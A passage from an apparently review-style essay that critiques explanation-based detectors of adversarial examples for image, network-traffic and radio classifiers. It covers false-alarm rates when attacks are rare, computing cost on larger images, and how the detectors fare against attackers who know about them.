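| Unaltered traffic | 0.50, 0.30, −0.10 | 0.48, 0.31, −0.10 | 0.0005 | Clean |
| Altered traffic | 0.10, −0.20, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | Adversarial |

They tested the detector on data from a network of 105 devices, with adversarial examples generated with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and DeepFool, and report that it significantly outperformed a state-of-the-art method.

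It is less clear how the detector would work in practice. The paper's formula trains the autoencoder only on SHAP values of traffic whose true label is malicious, but the true label of new traffic is unknown. If the detector examined all traffic, it might flag benign traffic as unfamiliar. If it examined only traffic that the classifier labels malicious, it would miss the attacks that matter most, those the classifier has mistaken for benign.

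The attacks may also be unrealistic. Sharma, Xue and colleagues limit how much the traffic's features can change, but a device may still be unable to send traffic with the altered features. Impossible combinations of features may be easier to detect than real attacks.

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) studies classifiers that recognise how a radio signal encodes information. As PGD attacks became stronger, the Shapley values of the signal's data points fell and more of them became negative. This is expected if the values explain the correct class, because they must add up to that class's output minus the base value, and the attack lowers that output. The paper also notes that the correct label of a received signal is uncertain, which makes it impractical to use SHAP directly on real signals. A detector can use Shapley values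 for the predicted class instead, but these may not fall in the same way.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a million inputs produce:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 100 | 99 |
| Normal inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and normal inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most of the image experiments above used roughly balanced test sets, so it is hard to tell from their results what share of alarms would be correct in practice.

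A flagged input is still 98 times as likely to be adversarial as an average one, so the detector may be useful if an alarm leads to a quick second check, such as taking another photograph. It is much less useful if an analyst has to investigate every alarm.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 normal images, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 normal images with no false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 normal images and Fidel and colleagues used fewer than 10,000, so neither study could confirm a rate that low.

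The detection rate also has to be high enough to withstand repeated attempts. If each adversarial input has a 1% chance of escaping detection and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A defender can limit this by blocking an account after several alarms, but false alarms will then block some ordinary users.

### Larger images and computing time

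The images in both 2019 detection studies were at most 32 by 32 pixels. Applying the detectors to ordinary photographs would require much more computation or storage:

| Detector | What grows | CIFAR-10 image | Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | Values in the signature | 640 | About 2 million, for 1,000 classes and 2,048 neurons |
| ML-LOO | Altered images to run through the network | 3,072 | 150,528 |

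A signature with two million values would be hard to train on, although the defender could keep only the values for the predicted class. Computing the signature may be fairly fast, because SHAP works back through only the end of the network, but Fidel and colleagues report no computing times.

Computation is a more serious problem for ML-LOO. It runs the classifier on 3,072 altered images per input, so checking a million inputs would take about three billion runs. Removing patches instead of single pixel values would require fewer runs, but the published results might not hold for that version. A service that has to answer immediately could also run the detector only on suspicious inputs, but it would need another way to choose them.

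A detector that uses the classifier's confidence needs almost no extra computation, since the classifier already computes it. One that uses the penultimate-layer activations needs only a small additional network. The defender should tune both as carefully as the attribution-based detector and compare all three at the same false-positive rate. If the results are similar, there is little reason to compute attributions for detection.

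### Attackers who know about the detector

An informed attacker tries to mislead the detector as well as the classifier. Knowing only the classifier isn't enough for this test, even if the attacker has all its parameters. The studies differ in how far they address it:

| Study | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | None; left to future work |
| Yang and colleagues | None in the main experiments |
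| Huber and colleagues | None among the results in the abstract |
| Sharma, Xue and colleagues | The attacker knows the classifier and targets only that |

Göpfert and colleagues did not propose a detector, so the test doesn't apply to their work.

Fidel and colleagues note that attacking their detector would not be straightforward because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients directly. This may make an attack harder, but it doesn't show that the detector would withstand one. They also cite a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector for relying on an additional neural network, since an attacker with full knowledge could fool both that network and the classifier. The same objection applies to Fidel and colleagues' method, which also uses a second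 network.

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), an explanation-based detector published in 2018, has faced more scrutiny, although it uses neither LIME nor SHAP. To protect a face-recognition network, it strengthens neurons associated with features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and weakens others. If this changes the network's prediction, AmI treats the image as adversarial. According to Ma and Ye's *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), Carlini reported in 2019 that AmI does not withstand the C&W attack.

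Ma and Ye re-examined the detector and found that its results depended heavily on one setting, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value of 60, they could not reproduce the published detection rates. They had to choose a suitable value for each attack:

| Attack | Published detection rate | Default setting | Setting chosen for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
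| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 97% |
| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 85% |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 91% |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 90% |

A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so can't choose the setting this way. The original evaluation also used only adversarial images, so it could not measure false alarms. Ma and Ye add that the results changed with the operating system and the software framework, but they base this on only a few images in each case.

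Ma and Ye also dispute Carlini's conclusion. AmI missed three C&W images with the default setting and caught all three with a setting of 5. But by their own counts, AmI with a setting of 5 also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the face-recognition network had classified correctly, a false-positive rate of 92%, compared with 0.2% for the default. A detector that flags nearly everything will also catch most attacks, so the three detections are very weak evidence for AmI. Ma and Ye also changed the setting after creating the adversarial images, whereas an informed attacker would take the new setting into account when creating them.
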